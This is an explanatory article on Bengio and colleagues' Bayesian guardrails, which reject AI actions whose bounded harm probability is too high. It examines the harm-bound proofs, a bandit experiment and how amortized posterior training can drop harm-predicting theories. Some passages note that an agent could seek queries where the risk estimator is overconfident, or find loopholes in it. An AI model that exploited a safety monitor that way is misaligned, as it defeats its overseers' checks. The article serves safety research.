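# Whether amortized posteriors are reliable enough for AI safety guardrails

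## Guardrails that reject actions by estimated harm

In AI safety, a guardrail checks each action an AI system proposes, such as running a script or answering a question about chemistry, and either allows or rejects it. Since 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have developed a family of proposals in which the guardrail rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, C.

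The guardrail would use Bayesian inference to estimate harm. It would weigh many rival hypotheses about the world by how well each accounts for the data, and derive the risk from all of them rather than from a single model. No computer can do this weighing exactly for hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world, so the proposals use amortized inference, in which a neural network learns in advance to approximate the result. Whether such a guardrail can be trusted depends heavily on how good the approximation is.

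Bengio's 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* compares testing a system before release to spot checks, which can reveal a problem but give little evidence that the system is safe. Deployment may differ from the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a capable system may recognize the test and behave well during it. Checking every action at run time is a narrower task because each check only has to assess one proposed action.

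### From data to a decision

The guardrail uses the available observations of the world, D, to assign weights to theories. A theory is a hypothesis about how the world generates data, and it also assigns a probability of harm to each action. One theory, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which. The guardrail uses the theories and their weights to estimate the harm of a proposed action, then compares the estimate with the threshold C. In the simplest case discussed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a theory specifies what tends to follow each action in each situation. The harm probability of an action is then the chance, under that theory, of landing in a harmful state.

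This example, with invented numbers, shows where the weights come from. A kitchen lamp flickered for a week and then stopped working, and someone wants to reach into the socket.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of a week's flicker | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a dangerous shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out bulb | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 64% | about 0 |
| Loose contact | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 29% | about 0 |
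| Damaged wiring | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 7% | 30% |

The prior is the probability of each theory before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each theory, then divides each product by the sum of the products, here 0.14, so that the results add up to one. These results are the exact posterior, written p(τ | D).

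The posterior predictive probability of harm is the average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Only damaged wiring contributes here, so the average is 0.07 × 0.30, or about 2%. With C at 5%, a guardrail that used this average would let the person reach in.

Even that is an improvement on ordinary machine learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that when two explanations fit the data equally well, standard training objectives don't reward a network for dividing probability between them, so it can settle on either one. If it settles on the explanation under which the action is harmless, it will confidently predict no harm and may be wrong.

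But averaging may not be cautious enough. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise humans whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can approve a harmful action if the right member is in the minority, so the only way to be sure of avoiding this is to follow the most alarmed member. Since real theories differ in plausibility, the paper limits how much an alarming but implausible theory counts. The result is a harm bound, a quantity computed from the posterior that is, with stated probability and under conditions on the prior, at least as large as the harm probability under τ*. In the lamp example, a cautious rule that still counted the damaged-wiring theory, at 7% probability, would put the risk at 30% and reject the action.

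### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

The experiment in the harm-bound paper has 1,024 theories, one for each string of ten binary digits, and a computer can score them all. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a much larger set, in which theories could be computer programs of any length. Each program's prior would be proportional to 2 to the power of minus L, where L is the length of its description in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, which keeps the long programs from outweighing the short ones. But there are infinitely many programs, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them to give any theory its exact weight.

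Inference is also difficult within each theory. Bengio and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with wet grass. It is easy to reason from cause to effect, such as estimating how likely wet grass is given rain. Reasoning backwards from wet grass to rain requires summing over every other kind of weather and over unstated facts, such as whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated facts, and a question about whether an action will hurt people leaves nearly everything unstated.

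Statisticians have long used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods to avoid such sums. These methods move from theory to theory and, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. But good theories may lie in separate clusters with wide stretches of bad theories between them, and the chain can stay in one cluster for a very long time. A guardrail that has to clear an action before it happens can't always wait for the chain to reach the other clusters.

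Amortization means training a neural network once, with a lot of compute, to output an approximation q of the posterior, so that each later query takes little more than a pass through the network. The network may also generalize, giving sensible weights to theories absent from its training that resemble ones it was trained on. The training signal can come from the prior times the likelihood, which a computer can often calculate for a given theory even when the sum over all theories is intractable. More compute can therefore improve q without new observations of the world. Bengio emphasizes this in announcing the harm-bound paper, saying that convergence needs "only" asymptotic compute, whereas many statistical guarantees need asymptotic data.

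The harm bounds apply to the exact posterior p, but the guardrail uses the amortized approximation q, which the bounds don't cover.

### How the proposal developed

In his February 2024 post on a cautious Scientist AI, Bengio set out the rule that the system should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action will cause major harm. Since the correct hypothesis must be among the plausible ones, checking them all would catch any danger that the correct one implies. Bengio named learned amortized inference as the way to make this check tractable. His greatest concern about the networks' errors was that a network might never find a hypothesis that deserves high probability.

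The harm-bound paper followed in August 2024 and appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. It replaces the informal rule with theorems and tests guardrails built on them in a toy world small enough for exact calculation. Its closing list of open problems is more relevant here. On the computation needed to estimate posteriors, Bengio and colleagues write that "a plausible answer would rely on amortized inference", and they cite work on causal graphs and language models as signs that it is feasible. Another open problem is how to correct conservatively for the dangerous mistakes that approximation error causes in a learned predictor.

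In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues made the guardrail one use of a larger design, the Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. The system represents the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed output violates at least one of them, and blocks the output if that probability is too high. In the short term they would fine-tune an existing language model to do this, and in the long term they would train a Bayesian system from scratch. They concede that researchers had so far tried the amortized methods only on narrow theories, short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models to generate, and that no one had yet shown that the methods could be scaled up.

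LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has developed the design further. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from March 2026, divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them and is the only part that has to be trustworthy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal version from the middle of the year, calls the estimating network the Predictor. It can answer a query directly or average over explanatory statements that a second network, the Explainer, proposes. The guardrail now measures how much an action raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer.

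The 2026 paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors are coordinated in a way that lets serious harm through. It explicitly excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute, a limit that LawZero's public statement on the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also acknowledges. The exact posterior remains an "idealized intractable target", and Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to quantify how far the Predictor falls short of it, a problem that the 2024 paper had already listed as open.

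### Four ways for the estimate to be wrong

The exact posterior can be wrong about the world. If an electrician wired the lamp so that the switch doesn't cut the current, and none of the candidate theories includes that possibility, Bayes' rule will divide all the weight among false theories even when applied correctly. Scarce data or a badly chosen prior can have a similar effect. More computing power doesn't help, because it only brings q closer to a mistaken p. The 2026 paper notes that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

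A second possibility is that the exact posterior is sound but the network approximates it poorly. Suppose q gives damaged wiring a probability of 0.1% where the exact posterior gives 7%. The average risk falls from 2% to 0.03%. A cautious rule that uses only plausible theories may now exclude damaged wiring, the theory that made it cautious. If q instead gives too much weight to a false alarm, the guardrail rejects an action needlessly.

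Even with a perfect q, a cautious guardrail must search at run time for the theory that makes the action look worst. There are too many theories to check one by one, so a search that finds nothing alarming may have stopped too early. Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no alarming theory exists, but would settle for search heuristics so good that their failure to find one inspires confidence. The harm-bound paper warns that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. A guardrail that only averages over theories avoids this problem but loses the protection of the bound.

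Finally, the guardrail may estimate the wrong thing. If "harm" covers shocks but not fires, the guardrail can estimate the lamp's risk accurately and still approve a repair that could start a fire. The proposals treat harm as a yes-or-no event that people describe in ordinary language, and use a posterior over interpretations of that description. This turns only part of the problem into inference. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in whether the variable means "harm occurred" or "harm was recorded". Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, but the difference matters when something tampers with the record. The 2026 paper calls the choice of harmful event a very difficult normative question and does not resolve it.

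These errors call for different remedies, because a safety margin can compensate for only some of them. Let B be the harm bound that the exact posterior would give for an action, and let b be the estimate of B that the network and search compute. The guardrail accepts the action only if b is at most C − ε, where C is the threshold on the probability of harm and ε is the safety margin. Suppose the true harm probability exceeds B with probability at most δ, and b falls short of B by more than ε with probability at most β. Then the chance that the guardrail accepts an action whose true harm probability is above C is at most δ + β. The terms ε and β account for errors in the network and search. If the true theory is missing, the limit δ may not hold, whatever the margin. A bad definition of harm makes C a threshold for the wrong thing.

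The 2026 paper proposes a margin of this kind for the Predictor. The idea is sound, but ε and β must both be small. Unless ε is smaller than C, the guardrail will reject every action. If C is one in a million for a catastrophic harm, an error of one percentage point, which would be excellent in a weather forecast, is ten thousand times C. β must be small because the estimate has a million chances to be too low when a system takes a million actions.

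It also matters which actions β refers to. The margin in the 2026 paper holds with high probability over the queries that arise in deployment, and Bengio and colleagues allow that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. An agent that wants its actions approved has a reason to look for those queries. The harm-bound paper also asks how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Overestimates need a limit too, since a guardrail that blocks everything is safe but useless, but that limit can be fairly loose. The requirement on underestimates is more demanding. An amortized posterior needs an ε well below C that holds for the actions a capable agent would actually propose, including those it picks because the estimate is wrong.

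## What the harm bounds prove and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues prove three upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory τ*. That probability is unknown, but each bound could be computed from the exact posterior, given enough time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the bounds differ. An agent proposes to run a cleanup script on a company's server, and harm means losing customer data. Three theories about what the script deletes have equal priors, and the evidence so far favors the one under which data loss is least likely. The guardrail's threshold C is 0.01.

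| Theory: the script deletes | Prior | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only temporary files | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some logs as well | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Live data as well | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The last column adds up to 0.0133, the posterior predictive probability of harm. A guardrail that used this average would narrowly reject the script. Nine-tenths of the estimate comes from a theory with a posterior probability of 2%.

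### Independent observations

Proposition 3.3 covers observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d. data). The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, then uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product as its estimate. In the example, the live-data theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.6 and the guardrail rejects the script.

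The proof starts from a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose τ* has a positive prior and no two theories make identical predictions. Then, as i.i.d. observations accumulate, the posterior of τ* tends to one. From some point on, τ* is the most probable theory and remains so. Write τ̃ for the theory with the largest product. Once τ* leads,

p(τ* | D) × harm(τ̃) ≥ p(τ̃ | D) × harm(τ̃) ≥ p(τ* | D) × harm(τ*).

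The first inequality holds because τ* has the larger posterior, and the second holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by p(τ* | D) gives harm(τ̃) ≥ harm(τ*), which is the bound.

The proposition's main weakness is that it holds only "from some point on". It guarantees that this point exists but doesn't specify when it comes, and a guardrail's own posterior doesn't show whether it has been reached. If the live-data theory is true, the server example hasn't reached that point, because the temporary-files theory still leads. The estimate of 0.6 would be correct, but the proposition wouldn't guarantee that.

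Bengio and colleagues describe how fast τ* gains on a rival. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of τ*'s posterior to the rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two theories predict. Theories that disagree only about rare events have a tiny divergence. Suppose the true theory, τ*, predicts an accident in one observation out of 1,000, a rival predicts one in 10,000, and the rival's prior is 1,000 times larger. The expected gap then takes about 4,900 observations to close. A guardrail against catastrophes would have to distinguish theories about much rarer events.

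Deployment data are rarely i.i.d., because an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees next and the world changes in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and drop it for the rest of their results.

### A floor under the true theory's posterior

Without independence, the posterior of the true theory τ* may never approach one, because the agent may only ever see data on which τ* and some rival agree. Proposition 4.2 guarantees only a lower bound. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* never falls below δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is its prior.

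The argument is based on the quantity W = 1 / p(τ* | D), which grows whenever evidence counts against the true theory τ*. Suppose the true theory gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads, a rival theory gives it 0.4, and each theory has a posterior of one half, so W is 2. Heads would raise the posterior of the true theory to 2/3 and lower W to 1.5. Tails would cut the posterior to 1/4 and raise W to 4. Since heads comes up 80% of the time, the expected value of W after the toss is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before the toss.

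The same thing happens in general. Bayes' rule updates W by dividing by the probability that τ* gives to the new observation. Taking the expectation multiplies by that same probability, because τ* generates the observations. The two cancel, so W can't grow in expectation. A sequence with this property is a supermartingale.

By Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, a non-negative supermartingale such as W has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell until it did, which contradicts the assumption. W starts at 1/P(τ*), so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/(δ × P(τ*)). The reciprocal of this bound, δ × P(τ*), is the floor.

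For the server with δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. The live-data theory's posterior, 0.02, is just above it. If that theory is true, the evidence has been misleading, since it has pushed the posterior down to 6% of the prior. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a true theory's posterior ever falls that far is at most 6%.

The probability 1 − δ is taken over the ways the data could have turned out if τ* is true, so it is not the probability that the posterior of τ* is above the floor given the data at hand.

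The floor also can't be raised without further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues construct two theories that disagree only about the first observation, which is either 0 or 1. That observation is certain to be 1 under the rival theory but has only probability δ of being 1 under the true theory. If it is 1 and the true theory had a small prior, the true theory's posterior drops to about δ times that prior and stays there forever, because the theories agree about everything that follows.

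### From the floor to a bound on harm

The floor leads to a bound in one step. Since τ* is one of the theories, the largest product of posterior and harm is at least as large as the product for τ*. Dividing by the floor compensates for how low the posterior of τ* may have sunk. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

harm(τ*) ≤ the largest value of p(τ | D) × harm(τ), divided by δ × P(τ*).

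This is Proposition 4.3, the weak bound. For the script it gives 0.012 / 0.0167 = 0.72. The bound is valid but uninformative, since it is higher than the harm probability under any of the three theories. Even if the live-data theory's product were ignored, the product for the temporary-files theory, 0.0009, would give a bound of 0.054. That is over five times the threshold, although the harm probability under that theory is one in a thousand.

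The weak bound gets worse as the prior on the truth shrinks. With the example's posteriors and harm probabilities held fixed, it equals 0.24 / P(τ*). Below a prior of 0.24 it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, and at a prior of 0.01 it is 24. A guardrail that averages over theories has a bound of the same form, because the average is at least as large as any single theory's posterior times its harm probability. For the script, this bound is 0.0133 / 0.0167, or 0.80, slightly worse than the weak bound.

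Proposition 4.5 avoids the division. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all more probable theories. The bound is the highest harm probability that any theory in this plausible set assigns.

In the server example, the temporary-files theory always counts as plausible, since its share of its own running total is 1. The logs theory's share is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 0.082, and the live-data theory's share is 0.02 / 1.00, or 0.02. With α = 0.015, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 0.6. With α = 0.05, the live-data theory is excluded and the estimate falls to 0.005.

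The proposition requires α to be smaller than δ × P(τ*). The running total never exceeds 1, so any theory whose posterior is at least α is in the plausible set. The floor keeps the posterior of τ* above α with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, then, the true theory is in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

| Rule | Estimate for the script | Decision at C = 0.01 | Guarantee at δ = 0.05 |
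|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive average | 0.0133 | Reject | None at this value |
| Largest product (Prop. 3.3) | 0.6 | Reject | Only for i.i.d. data, after an unknown time |
| Weak bound (Prop. 4.3) | 0.72 | Reject | Yes |
| Plausible set, α = 0.015 (Prop. 4.5) | 0.6 | Reject | Yes |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.005 | Accept | No, because α is above 0.0167 |

The only acceptance is in the last row, which uses the only plausible-set rule that breaks the condition. If the script does reach live data, that guardrail has allowed an action with a 60% chance of harm. An α of 0.05 still satisfies the condition for any δ above 0.15, so it comes with a guarantee at a little under 85% confidence instead of 95%. The choice of α therefore determines the confidence level, even when α is chosen for convenience.

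Proposition 4.5 has two strengths that matter for a guardrail. The floor applies to all times at once, so a single δ bounds the chance of failure over the system's whole life, however many checks it runs. Also, whether the plausible set contains τ* doesn't depend on the action under review. As long as the posterior is exact and τ* is in the set, an agent gains nothing by searching thousands of actions for one with a misleadingly low harm estimate.

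The bound limits the harm probability of each action, but risk builds up across accepted actions. A hundred actions with independent 1% risks have a 63% chance of causing at least one harm. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Predictor addresses this with a second limit. Besides the threshold for single outputs, people specify how far the deployed system may raise the log-odds of harm over a whole trajectory, compared with a system that always abstains.

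### What the proofs take for granted

All three bounds assume that the true theory, τ*, is among the candidates and has a positive prior. If P(τ*) is zero, the floor is zero and gives no protection. This is a very strong assumption for a guardrail that handles open-world requests, because τ* has to describe the whole process that generates the data, including how the agent chooses its actions. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds could rely on partial explanations, much as a cautious person can describe what might go wrong without modeling everything else. Such bounds might not require a single candidate that is right about everything.

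The candidates must also be countable, as computer programs are, meaning that one could list them even if the list never ended. The settings of a continuous parameter are not countable, and under a smooth prior each setting has probability zero, so the floor is again zero. For smooth families like this, other theorems show that the posterior concentrates near the true parameter, but a harm bound built on them would need extra assumptions about how harm varies between neighboring settings.

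The condition on α causes a more practical difficulty, since it involves the prior of a theory that nobody can identify. In a finite class of N theories with equal priors, any α below δ/N will do. An infinite class has no smallest prior, so any choice of α leaves some theories uncovered. Under the description-length prior, which halves with each extra bit, choosing α means guessing how long the true theory could be.

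Each theory must also supply a probability of harm. The mathematics places few restrictions on where this number comes from, and the observations need not record harm at all. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the specification of harm, "perhaps unreliably". The theorem would still hold, but it would bound harm as that specification defines it.

Every inequality above assumes that the posterior is exact. A co-author who introduced the paper by Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments". The co-author expected readers to object that many cautious rules would work given a Bayesian oracle and that the hard part is obtaining the oracle, and replied, "yes, I think so". The post describes the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

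The theorems show that when the true theory is unknown, the right level of caution can be calculated instead of guessed. However, they shift most of the difficulty to the inputs of that calculation.

### Overcaution as the price of a small α

Proposition 4.5 looks more useful in the server example than it would in practice, because the example gives the true theory a very high prior of 1/3. Under the description-length prior, a true theory that is a 100-bit program, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee then requires α below 4 × 10⁻³². A theory that explained anything of practical interest would be far longer and would require a far lower α.

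When α is this small, the plausible set can be huge. The definition limits its size because each new member has to enlarge the running total by at least a fixed proportion. In the server example, where the leading theory has a posterior of 0.90 and α is 0.015, no more than seven theories could qualify, however many candidates there were. With α at 4 × 10⁻³² and a leading theory at one half, the limit is above 10³¹. The set may be much smaller, but anyone searching it can't rely on that.

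A large set is hard to search and is also likely to contain a theory that predicts harm from the action. For example, a rival theory could match τ* on everything observed so far but add that running this particular script this evening will destroy the company. If the exception takes k extra bits to state, the rival's prior is 2⁻ᵏ times that of τ*. Both theories have predicted all the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors is still 2⁻ᵏ. Even when τ* has nearly all the posterior, the rival keeps about 2⁻ᵏ of it, and it remains plausible as long as this is at least α. With δ = 0.05, that includes any such rival up to about four bits longer than τ*.

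If the true theory is thousands of bits long, this leaves room for a rival theory to describe almost any imaginary disaster. More data of the same kind won't refute the rival, because only running the script would do that, and the guardrail blocks the script.

Bengio and colleagues put this first on their list of open problems. Some simple theories, they note, may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions while remaining consistent with a dataset of any size, and they ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, an idea from earlier work by Marcus Hutter and one of the paper's authors, Michael Cohen. A demonstration refutes theories that predict harm from the actions the mentor takes. It doesn't obviously help with actions no mentor has tried, and new actions are much of what people would want from a capable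 agent.

Designers can avoid overcaution by raising α, but this weakens the guarantee and eventually removes it. The steepness of this trade-off depends on the theories and the data, and Bengio and colleagues measured it in one small world.

### The exploding bandit

In machine learning, a bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay differently, and the player learns about them by pulling. Bengio and colleagues used a bandit with ten arms, each described by ten binary features that the agent can see. A hidden string of ten binary digits marks which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that are marked, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of one. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and the agent starts with equal priors on all of them.

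The bandit explodes, ending the episode, if any single reward exceeds a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit near the average reward they expected from the best arm. Because the noise follows a bell curve, an arm whose average is at the limit explodes on half of all pulls, one whose average is a point lower on about 16%, and one two points lower on about 2%. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to explode. This imitates a conflict between what the user wants, such as profit, and safety. The data are not i.i.d., because the agent's choices shift as it learns.

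An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail removes the arms whose estimated harm is above C, and if it removes all ten, the episode ends there. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of C:

- a guardrail that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, as in Proposition 3.3, although its assumptions don't hold here;
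- a guardrail that uses the worst case in the plausible set, as in Proposition 4.5, with various values of α;
- a guardrail that uses the posterior predictive average;
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true string and so uses the true harm probability.

The cheating guardrail shows the best performance the others could achieve. With it, almost no agents died when C was small, but many died when C was 0.1. Its estimates are perfect, so the deaths at 0.1 were due to the lenient threshold. If every pull carried a 10% risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls.

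The agent also never died under the averaging guardrail at small C. At larger C it died often, and it generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail.

The plausible-set guardrail's performance depended mostly on α. With α close to 1, the set shrinks towards the single most probable theory, so the guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. Rejecting fewer arms increased total reward up to a point, because the agent collected larger rewards before the explosion, but at C = 0.1 and high α, early deaths began to reduce the total. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. Raising C barely helped, because the risk estimates were far above the true risks. At intermediate α, the guardrail performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.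 The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail at low α.

The design of the bandit explains the paralysis at low α. At the first pull all 1,024 strings are equally probable, so every string is plausible for any α up to 1/1,024. The guardrail therefore evaluates each arm under the worst string for that arm, in which all of its active features pay. An arm has five active features on average, so its worst-case average reward is typically about 5, while its true average is typically about 2.5. As a result, many harmless arms look explosive, and the agent can correct this only by pulling arms, which the guardrail may block.

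How much reward an agent gains from recklessness seems to depend on details of the bandit. In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Bengio and colleagues reset the explosion limit in each episode to the average reward of that episode's best arm, so that arm always had a 50% chance of exploding. In that version, a high α led to early deaths and left the agent little opportunity to earn reward, and the paper mentions no range of α in which the added risk increased reward. In both versions, the agent is paralyzed at low α and dies often at high α.

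In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues checked the bound itself. An agent pulled arms at random over 10,000 episodes, with explosions and rejections switched off, and they counted how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. Proposition 4.5 guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ*). In this world P(τ*) is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. Above an α of about 0.001, the guaranteed frequency is negative, so the proposition guarantees nothing. For larger α, the measured frequency was well above the guaranteed one.

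The good overall frequency of overestimates came from less dangerous arms, where overestimating harm is easy and matters little. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. A guardrail can therefore score well across all actions and still fail on most of the ones it is meant to stop. Tests of an approximate version should report results for the most dangerous actions separately.

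All of these tests used exact posteriors, so any flaw in the results comes from the decision rule, the threshold or luck. But the tests provide no evidence about amortized posteriors. They don't show how much a learned q would raise the death rate, or whether an α that worked with p would work with q.

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no later test of these bounds with a learned posterior. The 2026 paper on the Predictor defines a different guardrail and supports it by theorem, so it isn't such a test. In September 2026, *AI Safety* (2026) still described the Scientist AI guardrail as a design.

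## How a posterior sampler is trained and where it errs

A network learns an amortized posterior, q, by lowering a loss that measures its error on training examples, so q depends on the loss and on where the examples come from. The most dangerous error is giving far too little weight to a theory that predicts harm, and the usual losses can be very low even when q has this error.

### Neural posterior estimation

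Neural posterior estimation trains on simulated pairs of theories and observations. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a theory from the prior.
2. Simulate observations, D, from that theory.
3. Feed D to the network, which outputs a distribution q over theories.
4. Adjust the network to lower −log q(τ | D), where τ is the theory that generated D.

In the lamp example, 7% of the simulations that produce a week's flicker start from damaged wiring. Over those simulations, the average loss is lowest when q gives damaged wiring 7%, its exact posterior. In general, as Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, explain, this training minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation,

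KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over theories of p(τ | D) × log [p(τ | D) / q(τ | D)],

averaged over the simulated observations.

The loss reaches its minimum when q equals p for every D that the simulator can produce. That minimum is the average uncertainty (entropy) of the exact posterior, which normally isn't zero. The minimum is usually unknown, so we can't tell from a final loss of 1.3, say, how much error remains.

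Because the loss is an average, it can also be close to its minimum while q is badly wrong for observations that the simulator rarely produces. Similarly, if a theory has a prior probability of one in a million, a training set of 100,000 pairs has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

Ko and Domke trained one small network of 4.55 million parameters to handle many statistical models with up to 16 unknown quantities and 256 observations each. A guardrail would need a simulator for everything a deployed system might observe, which is much more demanding.

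### Amortized variational inference

Amortized variational inference needs no simulator, only the prior times the likelihood of a given theory. The network receives D and outputs q. The training procedure draws theories from q, computes log q(τ | D) − log(prior × likelihood) for each, and adjusts the network to lower the average. Apart from a constant that the network can't affect, this average is the reverse KL divergence,

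KL(q ‖ p) = the sum over theories of q(τ | D) × log [q(τ | D) / p(τ | D)].

If the reverse KL is zero, q equals p. The constant is again unknown, since it comes from the intractable sum in Bayes' rule. The more serious difference is that reverse KL weights each theory by q instead of p, so a theory that q leaves out adds nothing to the divergence.

In the server example, the exact posterior gives a combined probability of 0.98 to the two theories under which live data survives and 0.02 to the live-data theory. The table shows both divergences, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when q gives the live-data theory different weights and splits the rest between the other two in the correct proportion.

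| Weight of the live-data theory in q | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 (exact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.020 | Infinite |

Under reverse KL, the penalty for deleting the live-data theory is only 0.02 nats, which is smaller than the penalty for tripling its weight. A guardrail should penalize the deletion more, because this theory supplies nine-tenths of the estimated risk. Noise in a training run could also easily hide a difference of 0.02 nats.

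Forward KL's infinite penalty rarely applies, so it is less safe than it looks. Most networks that output probabilities never give any option exactly zero, and cutting the live-data theory's probability to one in a million adds only 0.18 nats to the divergence. The penalty also shrinks with the theory's posterior probability. If the exact posterior is one in a million, cutting it a thousandfold adds about 0.000006 nats. Neither divergence depends on how much harm a theory predicts.

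### GFlowNets

A GFlowNet also learns from prior times likelihood, but it builds each theory in steps, for example by adding one statement at a time. The method treats probability as a fluid that flows from a single source, divides at every choice and collects at the finished theories. The amount that reaches each theory should equal its prior times its likelihood.

The network learns a forward policy, which gives the probability of each possible next step, and an estimate of Z, the total flow. A backward policy, either fixed or learned, divides a theory's score among the different paths that lead to it. For a path that ends in theory τ, the trajectory-balance loss is

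(log [Z × forward probability of the path] − log [score of τ × backward probability of the path])².

Suppose the damaged-wiring theory has a score of 0.01 and consists of two statements that the network can add in either order. If the backward policy treats the two orders alike, each path should carry a flow of 0.005. The lamp theories' scores add up to 0.14, so each path should have a forward probability of 0.005/0.14, or 3.6%. If the network gives one path a probability of 0.1% instead, the loss on that path is about 13.

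If the loss is zero on every path, the network generates each theory with exactly its posterior probability, and Z is the sum that Bayes' rule divides by. This loss has a known minimum, unlike the losses of the other two methods.

Training covers only the paths it samples, and the simplest way to get paths is to have the network generate them. A path that the network generates 0.1% of the time, with a loss of 13, adds 0.013 to the average loss. If the path's probability falls to one in a million, its loss rises to 110, but its contribution to the average falls to about 0.0001. If the network stops generating the damaged-wiring theory altogether, Z can settle at 0.13, the sum of the other two scores, and every path still sampled then has zero loss.

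In *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe a known weakness of trajectory balance. When applied to the network's own paths, it pushes the network in the same direction, on average, as reverse KL. They tested samplers on a target with 40 separate clusters in a plane and reported two bounds on the true log Z. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) falls short of log Z by the reverse KL, and the evidence upper bound (EUBO) exceeds it by the forward KL.

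Training the sampler on its own paths gave an EUBO of 273. Also replaying earlier samples, weighted to resemble the target, cut the EUBO to 0.88 but barely changed the ELBO, which went from −2.29 to −2.37. In five dimensions, a version that added sequential Monte Carlo, which improves a population of samples step by step, cut the EUBO from about 3,157 to 2.3. The ELBO also fell, from −5.2 to −11.5, so the sampler with far better coverage scored worse on reverse KL.

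Researchers have trained GFlowNets for causal graphs and language models, the two areas that Bengio and colleagues cite as precedents. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, and a GFlowNet can build any of them by adding one arrow at a time. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) describes a loss that compares the flow into each partial graph with the flow out of it. The training distribution gives every partial graph some chance of selection, though possibly a tiny one.

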